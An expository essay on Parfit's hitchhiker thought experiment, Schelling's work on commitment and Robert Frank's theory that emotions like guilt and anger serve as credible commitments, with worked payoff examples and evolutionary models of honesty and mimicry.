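# Parfit's Hitchhiker and Robert Frank's Theory of Emotions as Commitments

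## The stranded driver and the problem of making a promise believable

The British philosopher Derek Parfit published the thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker in 1984. A driver stranded in a desert offers a stranger a reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. Once home, the driver will no longer need the stranger and will be better off keeping the money. The stranger foresees this, doesn't believe the promise, and leaves. This is a commitment problem, a situation in which someone would gain by being bound now to an act that will later be against their interest. The American economist Robert Frank argued a few years later that emotions such as guilt and anger solve many of these problems. He was building on the work of another American economist, Thomas Schelling, who had studied since the 1950s how people make promises and threats believable.

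### Parfit's case

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, told the story in the first person. He is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. The only other driver near is a stranger. He manages to stop the stranger and offers a great reward for a rescue, but he has nothing to give on the spot, so he promises to pay when they reach his home. (The stranded person is therefore a motorist, and the name "hitchhiker" is a later one.)

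Parfit then makes two assumptions about himself. The first is that he is transparent, meaning that he cannot deceive others about his intentions or dispositions. If he tries to lie, a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. The second is that he is never self-denying, Parfit's term for never doing what one believes will be worse for oneself. Paying the reward after the ride would be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. Since he cannot hide this, the stranger knows it too and drives off.

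A person who is never self-denying need not be selfish. He may love his family and friends, count their happiness as part of his own, and act from many desires besides the desire to do well for himself. He only avoids acts that he believes will leave him worse off. He also makes no mistake in the desert, because Parfit was looking for cases in which the bad effects come from a person's disposition (a stable tendency to act in a certain way) and not from anything the person does. Parfit's earlier example, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion, depends on the view that a person's good consists in happiness, whereas the desert case was meant to work on any plausible view of what is good for a person.

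Parfit argues that the driver cannot simply decide to pay, even though that decision would get him home. The driver knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what he knows will be worse for him. "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do," Parfit writes. To decide to pay, the driver must believe that he will no longer be never self-denying when the payment is due. Parfit assumes that he would not believe this unless it were true.

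That last assumption matters because without it, a driver with too high an opinion of himself could sincerely promise to pay, ride home, and then discover that he would rather keep the money. If the assumption holds, a driver can decide to pay only if he really has changed and become trustworthy, in Parfit's sense of being disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for oneself. The objection therefore leads to Parfit's own conclusion that the driver would have done better with a different disposition.

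Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets out a version popular in decision theory, in which the traveler is about to die, the price is $100 from a cash machine in town, and the rescuer is perfectly selfish and extremely good at reading faces. The rescuer's skill exposes a lie, as the driver's blush did in the original. The logic is the same, though outside thought experiments it makes some difference whether honesty shows because some people are bad at lying or because others are good at catching them.

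### Working backward from the front door

Parfit gave no figures, but figures make the case easier to check. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000 to the driver, the reward is 100, and the ride costs the rescuer 10 in fuel and time.

| What happens | Driver gets | Rescuer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rescuer drives off | 0 | 0 |
| The rescuer gives the ride and the driver pays | 900 | 90 |
| The rescuer gives the ride and the driver does not pay | 1,000 | −10 |

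The method for solving a problem like this is backward induction, which means settling the last choice first and reasoning back to the start. The last choice belongs to the driver, standing at his own front door. He can have 900 by paying or 1,000 by not paying, and a never self-denying driver takes the 1,000. The rescuer chooses earlier, at the roadside, and can foresee this. For the rescuer the real comparison is between −10 and 0, so the rescuer drives on. Both end up with nothing, although 900 for one and 90 for the other was there to be had. (A rescuer who felt sorry for stranded people might stop anyway. The figures leave that out.)

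Real rescuers would rarely be certain either way. Let *p* be the chance that the driver pays. By stopping, the rescuer gains 90 with chance *p* and loses 10 with chance 1 − *p*, which comes on average to

90*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 10.

This is above zero, and the rescuer stops, only if *p*, the chance of being paid, is greater than 0.10. The rescuer may therefore stop even for a driver who seems likely to cheat. The threshold is the cost of the ride divided by the reward, so a driver can lower it by offering more. With a reward of 500, it falls to 0.02. But the rescuer can see that Parfit's driver will not pay, so *p* is zero and no offer is large enough. A larger reward would only give the driver more to gain by breaking his word.

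Transparency hurts the never self-denying driver in particular. Suppose rescuers could not read anyone's face, and 30 in 100 stranded drivers pay. Giving a ride would then earn a rescuer 20 on average, so rescuers would stop for everyone, and the never self-denying driver would get home for free. Parfit noted that it may be best for a person to appear trustworthy while remaining never self-denying, and he assumed full transparency partly to set that possibility aside. He thought the assumption had some basis in fact, since many people cannot lie convincingly and most are transparent to some degree.

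Economists will recognize the desert case as a trust game. One player has something of value and can either keep it or hand it to a second player, which makes it worth more. The second player is then free to give back any amount or nothing. If both care only about their own gains, backward induction leads to the same result as above. The second player would keep everything, so the first hands over nothing. In the desert, the rescuer is the first player, and the ride costs the rescuer 10 and is worth 1,000 to the stranded driver.

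In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) had already considered two players who would both gain from cooperating but would each gain more by cheating. Both need to be able to make binding promises if they choose at the same time, but only the second does if they choose in turn. In the desert, the rescuer chooses first, so only the driver needs to be able to bind himself, and he cannot.

### Schelling on commitment

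An extra option cannot hurt a person choosing alone, who is free to ignore it, but it can hurt when other people act on their forecast of what that person will do. Schelling's work on bargaining starts from this point. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of the later book, Schelling (1956) described a class of tactics that consist essentially in giving up freedom of choice voluntarily and irreversibly. A commitment device is anything that binds a person to a later act, whether by removing options or by changing what the person will then want. The driver would be better off if he were not free to keep the money, provided the rescuer could see this.

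Schelling's most telling example about promises is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve. He wants to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but both know that once free he will have no reason to keep quiet, so they may search desperately for a way to make the promise hold. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail. If he has nothing to confess, he might commit such an act in front of his captor. He would then have a reason to keep quiet after his release, so the kidnapper could let him go.

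Threats can be hard to believe for the same reason as promises. Suppose a motorist threatens to hit any car that does not give way. Carrying this out would damage both cars, so the motorist will prefer to brake when the moment comes. The other driver foresees this and keeps going. But if the motorist is visibly moving too fast to stop, the other driver has to yield. A successful promise, unlike a successful threat, still has to be carried out, so the stranded driver must pay after his promise has got him rescued.

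Most everyday promises do not need anything so drastic. Schelling observed that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. Contracts depend on an authority that can punish a breach and a way to detect one. Parfit's case has to exclude these by assumption. If the rescuer could easily sue the driver, paying would no longer be worse for the driver than refusing, and there would be no problem to solve.

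The reason the driver can't leave a deposit is more practical. He has nothing to give until he is home. If he could pledge a watch, it would work on the same principle as the old custom of exchanging hostages, which Schelling discusses. Provided he valued the watch at more than 100 and would get it back only on paying, he would lose more at his front door by keeping the money than by handing it over. But the rescuer would then have the last move, and could take the money and keep the watch. The pledge is safe only if it is worth much more to the driver than to the rescuer.

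Repeated dealings are probably the most common support for promises. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side values future agreements more than what it could gain by cheating today. When the parties expect no future dealings, they can sometimes create a substitute by dividing one large exchange into many small ones. In his example, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. If they give in small installments, neither ever risks more than one installment. Neither arrangement is available in the desert, because the two people are strangers who need never meet again, and the stranded driver can't pay in installments during the ride when the money is at the destination.

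### Character as a commitment

Without outside supports, something about the driver himself has to bind him. Schelling's 1956 essay already hints at this. He remarks that a clever negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. If someone at the door says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A person making a threat that would hurt him to carry out could pretend to want revenge enough to accept the harm, but this option is "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful." Schelling still treats character in these passages mostly as a bargaining asset that some people happen to have and others try to fake.

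Parfit took the thought further in a case he named after Schelling. An armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to go ahead, and under torture he cries out for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. The man could still open the safe, but the drug has changed what he wants, and his reeling about the room makes the change obvious. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", meaning acting irrationally from a motive that it was rational to acquire.

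A lasting trait would be more useful than a drug, which wears off and which few people carry. Schelling turned to such traits in a short 1978 paper, "Altruism, Meanness, and Other Potentially Strategic Behaviors." It adds to his earlier account the idea that a known character trait can commit a person as a burned bridge or a signed contract does. If others know that a person is generous or spiteful, they expect different conduct from that person and adjust their own. The title of a 2005 online discussion of the paper is a rule that illustrates this: *I hurt anyone who fails to help anyone who helps me*. When people know that someone lives by this rule, they have a reason to look after that person's helpers, which makes helping safer. Each punishment looks like wasted effort when considered alone, because hurting a bystander brings nothing back. The paper contains no equations or data, so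 it is better read as a suggestion about what such traits could do than as evidence that people have them for this reason.

The philosopher Fileva reads Schelling as asking mainly when one person has good reason to believe that another will keep a commitment, and much less about why anyone should keep it. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, also stresses that Schelling gave weight to information as well as commitment. The stranded driver's problem involves both. He needs a motive to pay that will last until he is home, after the rescue is over. Either he cares about keeping his word for its own sake, or breaking it must leave him worse off than paying the 100 would, perhaps through guilt, as Frank later proposed. The rescuer must be able to detect that motive at the roadside clearly enough to put the chance of payment above 10 in 100. If only 5 in 100 stranded drivers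 pay and nobody can tell which ones, the rescuer loses 5 on average by giving a ride, and so leaves even the honest driver in the desert.

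## How guilt and anger can bind a person to a promise or a threat

Emotions can give a person a lasting motive of this kind and also make it visible to others. Frank (1987) reached this view in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* by asking which tastes a self-interested person would choose if he could, whereas economists normally take tastes as given. He found that the tastes that would help people solve commitment problems were very different from those in standard economic models. A blush that exposes a lie is embarrassing at the time, but a person known to blush has a great advantage wherever others need to trust him.

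Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, applied the idea to guilt, anger, envy and love. In the desert example, suppose the driver would feel guilty if he broke his word, and avoiding that guilt is worth 300 to him. At his front door, keeping the money now brings him 1,000 − 300 = 700, while paying still brings 900, so he pays. He can foresee this in the desert, so he can promise sincerely. The rescuer sees signs that the driver is prone to guilt, expects him to pay, and gives him the ride. The driver never feels the guilt, because he keeps his promise.

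Frank compares an emotion such as guilt or anger to a tax. A hungry person may refuse to eat but stays hungry, and a person who lets an injury pass goes on resenting it. The feeling makes one course of action less attractive without ruling it out, so Miettinen calls a preference for not lying only "a partial commitment device." Frank asks readers to imagine losing an envelope with their name on it and $1,000 inside. A person who would return it without hesitation might still keep $50,000. Similarly, the stranded driver can raise his offer to the rescuer only so far before it stops being credible. If he would pay up to 300 to avoid the guilt of breaking his promise, he can credibly promise 100 or 250, but not 500.

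### Cheating, deterrence, bargaining and marriage

Frank illustrates the cheating problem with two friends who want to open a restaurant together, an example retold in a Prospect essay. One would cook and could overstate what the food costs, while the other would keep the books and could falsify them. If both care only about money, either they never open the restaurant or they cheat each other and ruin it. If both would feel guilty about cheating, and can see this in each other, they can go ahead.

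Anger can deter a theft even when punishing the thief would leave the victim worse off. In Frank's example, Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it, Jones can go to court, get the briefcase back and have Smith jailed for 60 days, but he will lose $300 in earnings for the day. Pressing charges would therefore leave him $100 worse off than letting the theft go. Jones is also about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to make an example of Smith. If Smith knows that Jones will press charges only when he gains by it, he can steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith expects the theft to make Jones angry enough to give up a day's pay, or even a week's, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to go to court.

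In bargaining, it helps to dislike unfair deals, a feeling Frank connects with envy. Suppose two people can earn $1,000 together, and one of them makes a final offer on how to split it. If his partner cares only about money, the partner will take $50 rather than nothing, so $50 may be all he gets. The partner gets a better offer if he would feel worse about accepting $50 than about walking away, and the person making the offer knows this.

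In the marriage problem, each partner gives up a good deal for a shared home and children, and risks losing what they gave it up for if the other leaves for someone better. Love makes leaving unattractive even when a better partner appears. The Prospect essay contrasts this with blue tits. Dutch researchers found that when a sparrowhawk wounds a male during egg laying, his mate promptly looks for another. This is sensible for the bird, but people who expected it of each other would be slow to marry. Love is probably a weaker commitment device than guilt in one respect, because it has to last for decades and sometimes doesn't.

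### How other people learn of the disposition

These feelings work as commitments only if others can tell who has them. Frank credits Schelling and several other earlier writers with the idea that an irrational disposition can be profitable. He claims as his own contribution an account of how other people detect such a disposition, and he proposes two ways they can do so.

One is reputation, which Frank argues is informative because people overvalue immediate gains. Without that bias, a clever person with no conscience would cheat only when nobody could find out, and so would have the same clean record as an honest one. Ainslie (2006), in *Emotion*, reviews experiments in which humans and animals discount future rewards hyperbolically, meaning that a reward loses value steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. Suppose, for simplicity, that a gain or loss of size *A* that is *D*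 months away feels like *A*/(1 + *D*). Cheating a customer would bring a trader 50 at once and cost him 100 in lost business three months later. Six months beforehand, the gain feels like 50/7, or about 7, and the loss like 100/10, or 10, so he intends to be honest. When the opportunity arrives, the gain feels like 50 and the loss like 100/4, or 25, so he cheats.

A trader who cheats feels guilty as soon as he takes the money, so delay doesn't weaken the guilt's effect. If his guilt offsets 30 of the gain, cheating leaves him only 20, less than the 25 he gets from honesty, so he stays honest. People who are honest only out of prudence lack this guilt, so they will sometimes cheat even when it's unwise, and some of them will be caught. Suppose half of all traders feel guilt and keep clean records, while 6 in 10 of the others acquire bad ones. Of every 100 traders, 70 then have clean records,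 and 50 of those 70, or 71 percent, feel guilt.

Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that evolution didn't simply make people more patient because it modifies what is already there. Steep discounting of future rewards may have served people well before they lived in complex societies, and guilt may have come later as a check on it. Collins admits that this history may be false. He also thinks Frank gives too little credit to plain calculation, since people do adjust their conduct to the chance of getting caught.

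The other route is through involuntary signs. Frank lists posture, breathing, vocal pitch and timbre, sweating, facial muscle tension and eye movement. He describes a young man who sat on some steps at a political rally in Berkeley, drugged and expressionless. An Irish setter came out of the crowd, circled him and urinated on his back. The young man didn't move. Anger would have done him no good by then, because his shirt was already wet. He needed an expression that would warn the dog off beforehand.

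Some of these signs are hard to fake because people have little control over them. Nobody can blush, or stop blushing, at will. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) notes that researchers tell a felt smile from a contrived one by a muscle around the eye. Frank also argues indirectly, using an example from butterflies. Monarchs taste foul, and predators learn to avoid their wing markings. Viceroys have similar markings, and Frank describes them as tasting better. (Biologists have since found that viceroys taste bad too, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the example.) If any butterfly could copy the markings immediately and without effort, mimics would multiply until predators had no reason to heed the markings. People still heed signs of honesty, so those signs must be slow or difficult to copy for someone who lacks an honest disposition.

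This argument supports the view that the signs are informative on average, but it doesn't establish how informative. Frank accepts that some liars succeed. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had the impression of a man who kept his word. Collins is less satisfied, because faking emotion seems easy to him and many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may stay rare because people catch them too often, in which case reputation matters more than faces. The lost envelope example doesn't settle the question either. Most people feel sure that they know someone who would return the envelope. They would never have learned of an earlier theft, so their confidence must rest on a sense of how bad that person would feel. Frank recognizes that such confidence is sometimes misplaced.

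### Hirshleifer's affections and passions

The American economist Jack Hirshleifer first put forward the same idea in a 1984 working paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, which appeared in a book in 1987. In *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), he distinguished affections, which are stable goodwill or ill will toward particular people, from passions, which are responses to friendly or unfriendly acts. Frank's list of emotions does not separate the two. A stranded driver who loved the rescuer would pay out of affection, and one who was grateful for the ride would pay out of passion. Between strangers, only gratitude is likely. Frank's guilt doesn't fit well in either category, because it is a response to the driver's own conduct.

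Both kinds of emotion can lead a self-interested person to cooperate, but they don't always do so. Hirshleifer's example of failure is King Lear, whose benevolence does not win cooperation. In the play, Lear hands over his kingdom before his elder daughters have done anything for him, and afterward they have nothing more to gain by treating him well.

Hirshleifer also insists that an emotion must bring material gains, not just good feelings, to survive in competition with rational self-interest. Guilt meets this condition in the desert because the rescue is worth far more to the driver than the reward he pays. Jones's anger meets it only if thieves notice the anger in time. If they don't, he loses an extra $100 at every theft, and people like him do worse than people who let thefts go.

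### Whether paying is rational

Frank uses "rational" and "self-interested" as synonyms, so an act of guilt or anger that goes against a person's interests is irrational by definition. He says this choice of terms is not important. Other writers call an act rational if it is an effective way of getting whatever the person wants, and Frank notes that by this standard even the bloodiest family feud may be rational. Philosophers disagree about whether a good reason to acquire a disposition is also a good reason to act on it, which is harder to settle by definition.

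Parfit was examining the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever will be best for himself. If this theory is right, the driver should make himself trustworthy if he can. But Parfit denied that acting on a motive must be rational whenever the motive was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. His counterexample is a man who takes a drug to make himself irrational during an armed robbery. The man would be foolish to regain his senses while the robber is still in the house, but it is still irrational for him to beg the robber to kill his children.

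Perhaps the driver could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that keeping promises is rational. Parfit tests this possibility with a case he calls My Slavery. Two people share a desert island, both transparent and never self-denying, until one becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even at a cost to himself. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he uses it to make the other man his slave. The slave can't escape by killing his master, because the bomb explodes unless the master regularly dials a secret number. Instead, he frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in, which he does by making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. His master can see the change and stops making threats. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the master threatens to set off the bomb unless the other man gives him a coconut. The other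 man refuses, and both die.

In Parfit's view, it was rational to acquire the belief, because doing so was almost certain to end the slavery, but it was not rational to refuse to hand over the coconut. A belief can be useful but false, so even if it is useful to believe that one should keep costly promises, it doesn't follow that one should. Parfit leaves open whether there are other reasons to keep them.

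The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared people who do what is best for themselves at every choice with people who keep mutually beneficial agreements when they expect their partners to do the same. If people can read one another fairly well, those who keep agreements do better, because others are willing to deal with them. Gauthier concluded that acts which express the better disposition are themselves rational. Parfit's cases are meant to show that this does not follow, but the coconut case seems to count more against carrying out threats than against keeping promises. In his later work, Gauthier held that a person should carry out a commitment only if this leaves him better off than if he had never made it. The driver who pays passes this test because he ends up with 900 instead of nothing, but the man who dies over a coconut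 fails it.

The philosopher Edward McClennen makes a related proposal called "resolute choice", which means adopting a plan and then sticking to it. Piper observes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* that resolute choice doesn't require people to keep promises regardless of the preferences and circumstances on which they based the choice.

Functional decision theory, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports paying for a different reason. On the more standard causal decision theory, a person should judge an act by what it will cause, and paying afterward can't cause a rescue that has already happened. On functional decision theory, a person should choose as if he were setting the result of his way of deciding everywhere it is used, including in a prediction of what he will do. The Alignment Forum page applies this to the driver, who in the desert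 already has a model of how the hitchhiker will decide in town. If the hitchhiker's way of deciding leads him to pay, the model shows him paying, and he can truthfully say that he will. Otherwise he can't truthfully say so, and he dies in the desert.

This matters even if the rescuer sometimes misjudges drivers. Let *q* be the chance that the rescuer correctly judges whether a driver will pay, and so takes those who will and leaves those who won't. A driver who pays gets 900*q* on average, and one who doesn't gets 1,000(1 − *q*), so paying is the better policy if *q* is above about 0.53. A causal decision theorist will accept the arithmetic but reply that a driver who is already home has the 1,000, so the averages are no longer relevant to his choice.

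Parfit, Gauthier and the functional decision theorists all discuss a driver who would be better off keeping the money. Frank's driver wants something different. He would feel guilt worth 300 if he kept the money, so paying is the better option for him at the door, and causal decision theory recommends it too. If happiness is what makes a life go well, paying isn't even a sacrifice, since keeping the money would make him less happy. The philosophical problem remains for a driver who feels no guilt but values his word, and who would be happier with the money.

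One difficulty with Frank's solution is that nobody can decide on the spot to feel guilty. He thinks character needs practice, and gives this as a reason to tip in a city one will never visit again. The tip buys no better service, but it helps maintain the feelings that make a person honest elsewhere. The Prospect essay objects that this turns generosity into an investment in being trusted. The objection has some force, because someone who tips only for this reason is again calculating their own advantage.

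### Threats in the service of extortion

This mechanism is not limited to honest uses. Parfit distinguishes a warning, which would hurt only the other person if carried out, from a threat, which would hurt both people. Among transparent people who are never self-denying, a threat-fulfiller can refuse to cooperate unless he gets the largest share, and the others will give it to him because refusing would be worse for them. He can also enslave them, as on the island. Parfit concludes that if everyone were transparent, it would probably be best for each person to be trustworthy and to ignore threats.

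Anger can make an unreasonable demand more believable. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which one player proposed how to split a dollar and another could accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Before making the offer, the proposer received a demand and a short video of the other player, who was actually a trained actress looking either angry or neutral. Proposers had reason to doubt a demand for 70 percent, and they offered more if she looked angry when she made it. When she demanded 50 percent, her expression made no difference.

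*Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which letting one side send messages led to more costly punishment, and threats deterred the other side from taking advantage. The paper explains this with a model in which anger depends on what people believe and expect.

The same anger can make a person refuse to give in, and two such people can do each other great harm. Frank opens his book with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia whose feud lasted more than 35 years. Each attack was revenge for the one before, and either family could have ended the feud by not avenging the latest attack. On New Year's night in 1888, the Hatfields tried to end it by killing every remaining member of the main McCoy family. They killed a son and a daughter, but the father escaped and spent the following years trying to kill Hatfields.

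## How honest people can survive among those who imitate them

Parfit remarked that it may be best to appear trustworthy without being so. Someone who manages this, a mimic, gets the ride home and keeps the promised reward too. If people inherit their dispositions, or copy whoever does well, mimics should spread, as they would among butterflies with easily copied markings. Frank tried to show that honest people can survive among mimics without driving them out.

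### A joint venture with a possible cheat

Frank's model uses the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves a short sentence, and if both inform on each other, each serves a long one. If only one informs, that prisoner goes free and the other serves the longest sentence. Whatever the other does, each prisoner does better by informing, but both would be better off if they both stayed silent than if they both informed.

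Frank's version is a joint venture, like the restaurant whose two owners could each cheat the other. One partner's earnings are as follows.

| | Other partner cooperates | Other partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Cheats | 6 | 2 |

Suppose some people always cooperate in such ventures and the rest always cheat. If nobody can tell them apart, a cheat earns 2 more than an honest person whoever the partner is, and honest people die out. If everyone can tell them apart without effort, honest people work only with each other and earn 4, while cheats can work only with each other and earn 2. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* illustrates the second case with a world where every cheat is born with a letter D on the forehead.

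In his 1988 book, Frank considered a case in which people can identify an honest partner by paying a scrutiny cost of 1. An honest person who pays it earns 4 − 1 = 3. An honest person who accepts the first partner available earns 4 if that partner is honest and nothing otherwise, which averages 4*h* if *h* is the share of honest people. The two policies earn the same when 4*h* = 3, so *h* = 0.75.

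The population tends to return to this mix. When fewer than 75 percent are honest, honest people pay for scrutiny and earn 3. Cheats can deal only with each other and earn 2, so honesty spreads. When more than 75 percent are honest, scrutiny isn't worth its cost, so people stop checking. At 80 percent, for example, honest people earn 3.2 on average and cheats earn 5.2, so cheating spreads until people start checking again.

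With these payoffs, the honest share of the population is *h* = 1 − *C*/4, where *C* is the cost of scrutiny. If scrutiny costs 0.4, 90 percent of people are honest. The share falls to half when scrutiny costs 2. Above that cost, honest people who pay for scrutiny earn less than the 2 that cheats earn from each other, and honesty disappears.

The model assumes that anyone who pays for scrutiny can find an honest partner, which is a strong assumption when honest people are rare. Suppose instead that checking each candidate costs 1 and one person in ten is honest. An honest person would have to check ten candidates on average, spending 10 to earn 4. The model is therefore better at explaining how an honest majority could last than how the first few honest people could have found each other.

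### When honest and dishonest people look alike

In the 1987 article, Frank had treated the signs of honesty as only partly reliable. Each person gives off a signal, which can be thought of as a score for tone of voice, facial expression and so on. Honest people score higher on average, but chance raises or lowers everyone's score, so the two groups' scores overlap. *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野 2021), a Japanese review of the article, gives an example in which dishonest people score between 0 and 4, with an average of 2, and honest people score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3. Anyone who scores above 4 must be honest, and anyone who scores below 1 must be dishonest.

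For scores in between, the chance that a person is honest is

*h f*ₕ / (*h f*ₕ + (1 − *h*) *f*_d),

where *f*ₕ and *f*_d measure how common the score is among honest and dishonest people. The answer depends on the base rate, the share of honest people in the population, as well as on the score. Someone who scores 3 is honest with a chance of 0.44 if 30 percent of the population is honest, and 0.81 if 70 percent is.

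The payoffs in this example are 4 for cheating an honest partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual cheating and 1 for getting cheated. People can also choose a limited venture that pays 2 and leaves no room for cheating. An honest person prefers the full venture if the partner is more likely than not to be honest. Everyone wants a partner with a high score, so the two highest scorers pair off, then the next two, and so on.

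When honest people are very rare, only those who score above 4 can trust each other. About 14 percent of honest people do, and they earn 3 while everyone else earns 2. Honest people therefore average 2.14 and cheats 2, so the honest share of the population grows. When nearly everyone is honest, honest people earn 3, but the 86 percent of cheats who score high enough to find a trusting partner earn 4. Cheats then average about 3.7, so their share grows. With a scrutiny cost of 0.25 added, honest people earn slightly more than cheats when they make up 48 percent of the population and slightly less at 62.5 percent, so the population settles somewhere in between.

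This version deals with the problem of the first honest people, but only because some of them have faces that no cheat can copy. Suppose instead that one person in a hundred is honest, and that the best available sign is ten times as common among honest people as among cheats. Someone who shows the sign then has only about a 9% chance of being honest. Nobody would risk a full venture on that, so honest people would earn no more than cheats, and nothing would make them more common. It seems doubtful that any sign of honesty is impossible for cheats to copy, given how many successful liars there are.

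### A rescuer who is sometimes wrong

The base rate matters in the desert too. With the same figures as before (a rescue worth 1,000, a reward of 100 and a ride costing 10), let *r* be the chance that the rescuer judges a driver's character correctly. If the rescuer acts on this judgement, an honest driver does better on average than a dishonest one once *r* exceeds about 0.53, barely better than a coin toss, by the same arithmetic as for *q*.

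But a rescuer may have no reason to act on the judgement. Stopping for a driver is worthwhile if the chance that the driver will pay is above 0.10. If half of all drivers are honest, a driver who looks dishonest has a 1 − *r* chance of being honest, so refusing such drivers is worthwhile only when *r* exceeds 0.9. A rescuer who is right 80 percent of the time would gain 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 on average by stopping for a driver who looks dishonest. This rescuer stops for everyone, so dishonest drivers do better than honest ones.

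In general, it is worth refusing suspicious-looking drivers only if *r* is greater than 9*h*/(1 + 8*h*).

| Share of drivers who are honest | Accuracy above which refusing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.50 |
| 50 percent | 0.90 |
| 90 percent | 0.99 |

Widespread honesty therefore encourages cheating. The more honest drivers there are, the more often a driver who looks dishonest is actually honest, and the less sense it makes to leave anyone behind. If rescuers judge drivers correctly 80 percent of the time, honest drivers do better than cheats when they make up between about 3 and 31 percent of the total. Above that range, rescuers pick up everyone and cheats do better. Below it, even an honest-looking driver is too risky to pick up, so rescuers drive past everyone.

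A bigger reward makes the problem worse. With a reward of 500, a rescuer needs only a 0.02 chance of payment, so if half of all drivers are honest, refusing anyone is worthwhile only if the rescuer's accuracy is above 0.98. With a reward of 20, any accuracy better than chance would be enough. Judging character is most useful when someone would lose a lot by trusting the wrong person compared with the possible gain, which is not the rescuer's situation in Parfit's desert.

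### The ultimatum game and rising demands

The economist Joseph Harrington published a comment on Frank's 1987 model in 1989, and Frank replied. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari asked more generally which preferences would evolve. In their approach, people act rationally on whatever preferences they have, but their material gains determine how common those preferences become. A taste that sometimes costs money can spread if it leads others to treat the person who has it better.

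They applied this idea to bargaining like that in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a single offer and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Frank's example of splitting $1,000 was such a game. Suppose the players are dividing 4 euros in whole euros. A responder known to refuse anything under 2 euros gets an offer of 2, and one known to refuse anything under 3 gets an offer of 3. As long as proposers can see what each responder will refuse, the most demanding responders earn the most, so demands rise from one generation to the next until proposers keep almost nothing.

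Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen, of the University of Amsterdam, built on these ideas in a 2021 paper on the evolution of morality. Van Veelen credits Frank with the paper's central idea in a Cambridge University Press blog post, *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book*. The idea is that being committed to an act can benefit someone even when the act itself leaves them worse off. He recalls that he found the book convincing and then went on writing papers about prisoner's dilemmas.

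Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that commitment can change how an existing partner behaves and can also make a person more attractive as a partner. Trustworthiness does both, but a readiness to refuse low offers does only the first, because a proposer who can choose will look for someone less demanding. This is a reason to expect anger to be most useful against people who can't easily walk away.

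Mimics are a problem here too. A responder does best by seeming ready to refuse a low offer but accepting it when it comes. Mimics do well when everyone else's threats are sincere, but if there are enough mimics, proposers stop believing anyone. A population without any commitment isn't stable either, since a person whose commitment is visible would do better than the rest. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore expect a never-ending "tug of war" between proposers, committed responders and mimics.

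They do not explain in detail how committed people keep an advantage over fakers, and suggest looking instead at how people behave. People do refuse unfair offers and repay trust, so some way of making commitment work must have evolved. This inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations of the same behavior.

### Kinship, repetition and group selection

The usual explanations of human cooperation rely on kinship or repeated dealings. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Repeated dealings support cooperation because a cheat loses future agreements, as Schelling pointed out. Cooperation could also spread through group selection,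 in which groups with helpful norms outcompete other groups.

Akdeniz and van Veelen object that kinship and repeated interaction don't explain why humans differ from other primates. Members of a hunter-gatherer group are about as closely related as members of a chimpanzee or gorilla group, and other primates also deal with the same individuals repeatedly. Humans are special, in their view, because they make a living by planning ahead together, which gives them far more chances to let each other down.

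They also argue that kinship predicts the wrong kind of behavior. Relatedness to a particular person is a single number, so it should lead to the same degree of goodwill toward that person in every situation. Yet people will give up money both to reward someone who trusted them and to hurt someone who made a mean offer. When relatives live close together, the benefit of helping them can also cancel out if a sibling's extra children compete for food and space with the helper's other relatives.

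O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, notes that most theorists trace the earliest moral feelings, such as distress at a relative's pain, to kin selection. Commitment could have built on these feelings, so those who favor kinship as an explanation don't need it to account for every moral feeling.

Andrew Delton and colleagues offered a stronger defense of repetition in 2011. They argued that people are generous to strangers because truly one-off meetings were rare in the past, and people lose much more by cheating someone who turns out to be a long-term partner than by occasionally being kind to someone who never returns. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that it would be better still to cheat at the first meeting and start cooperating only if there is a second. They add that people are quite good at telling when they are likely to meet again. As for the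 difference between species, the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock has suggested that reciprocity is rare in other animals because arranging future exchanges takes language. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that language matters, but regard it as part of the same way of life that creates commitment problems.

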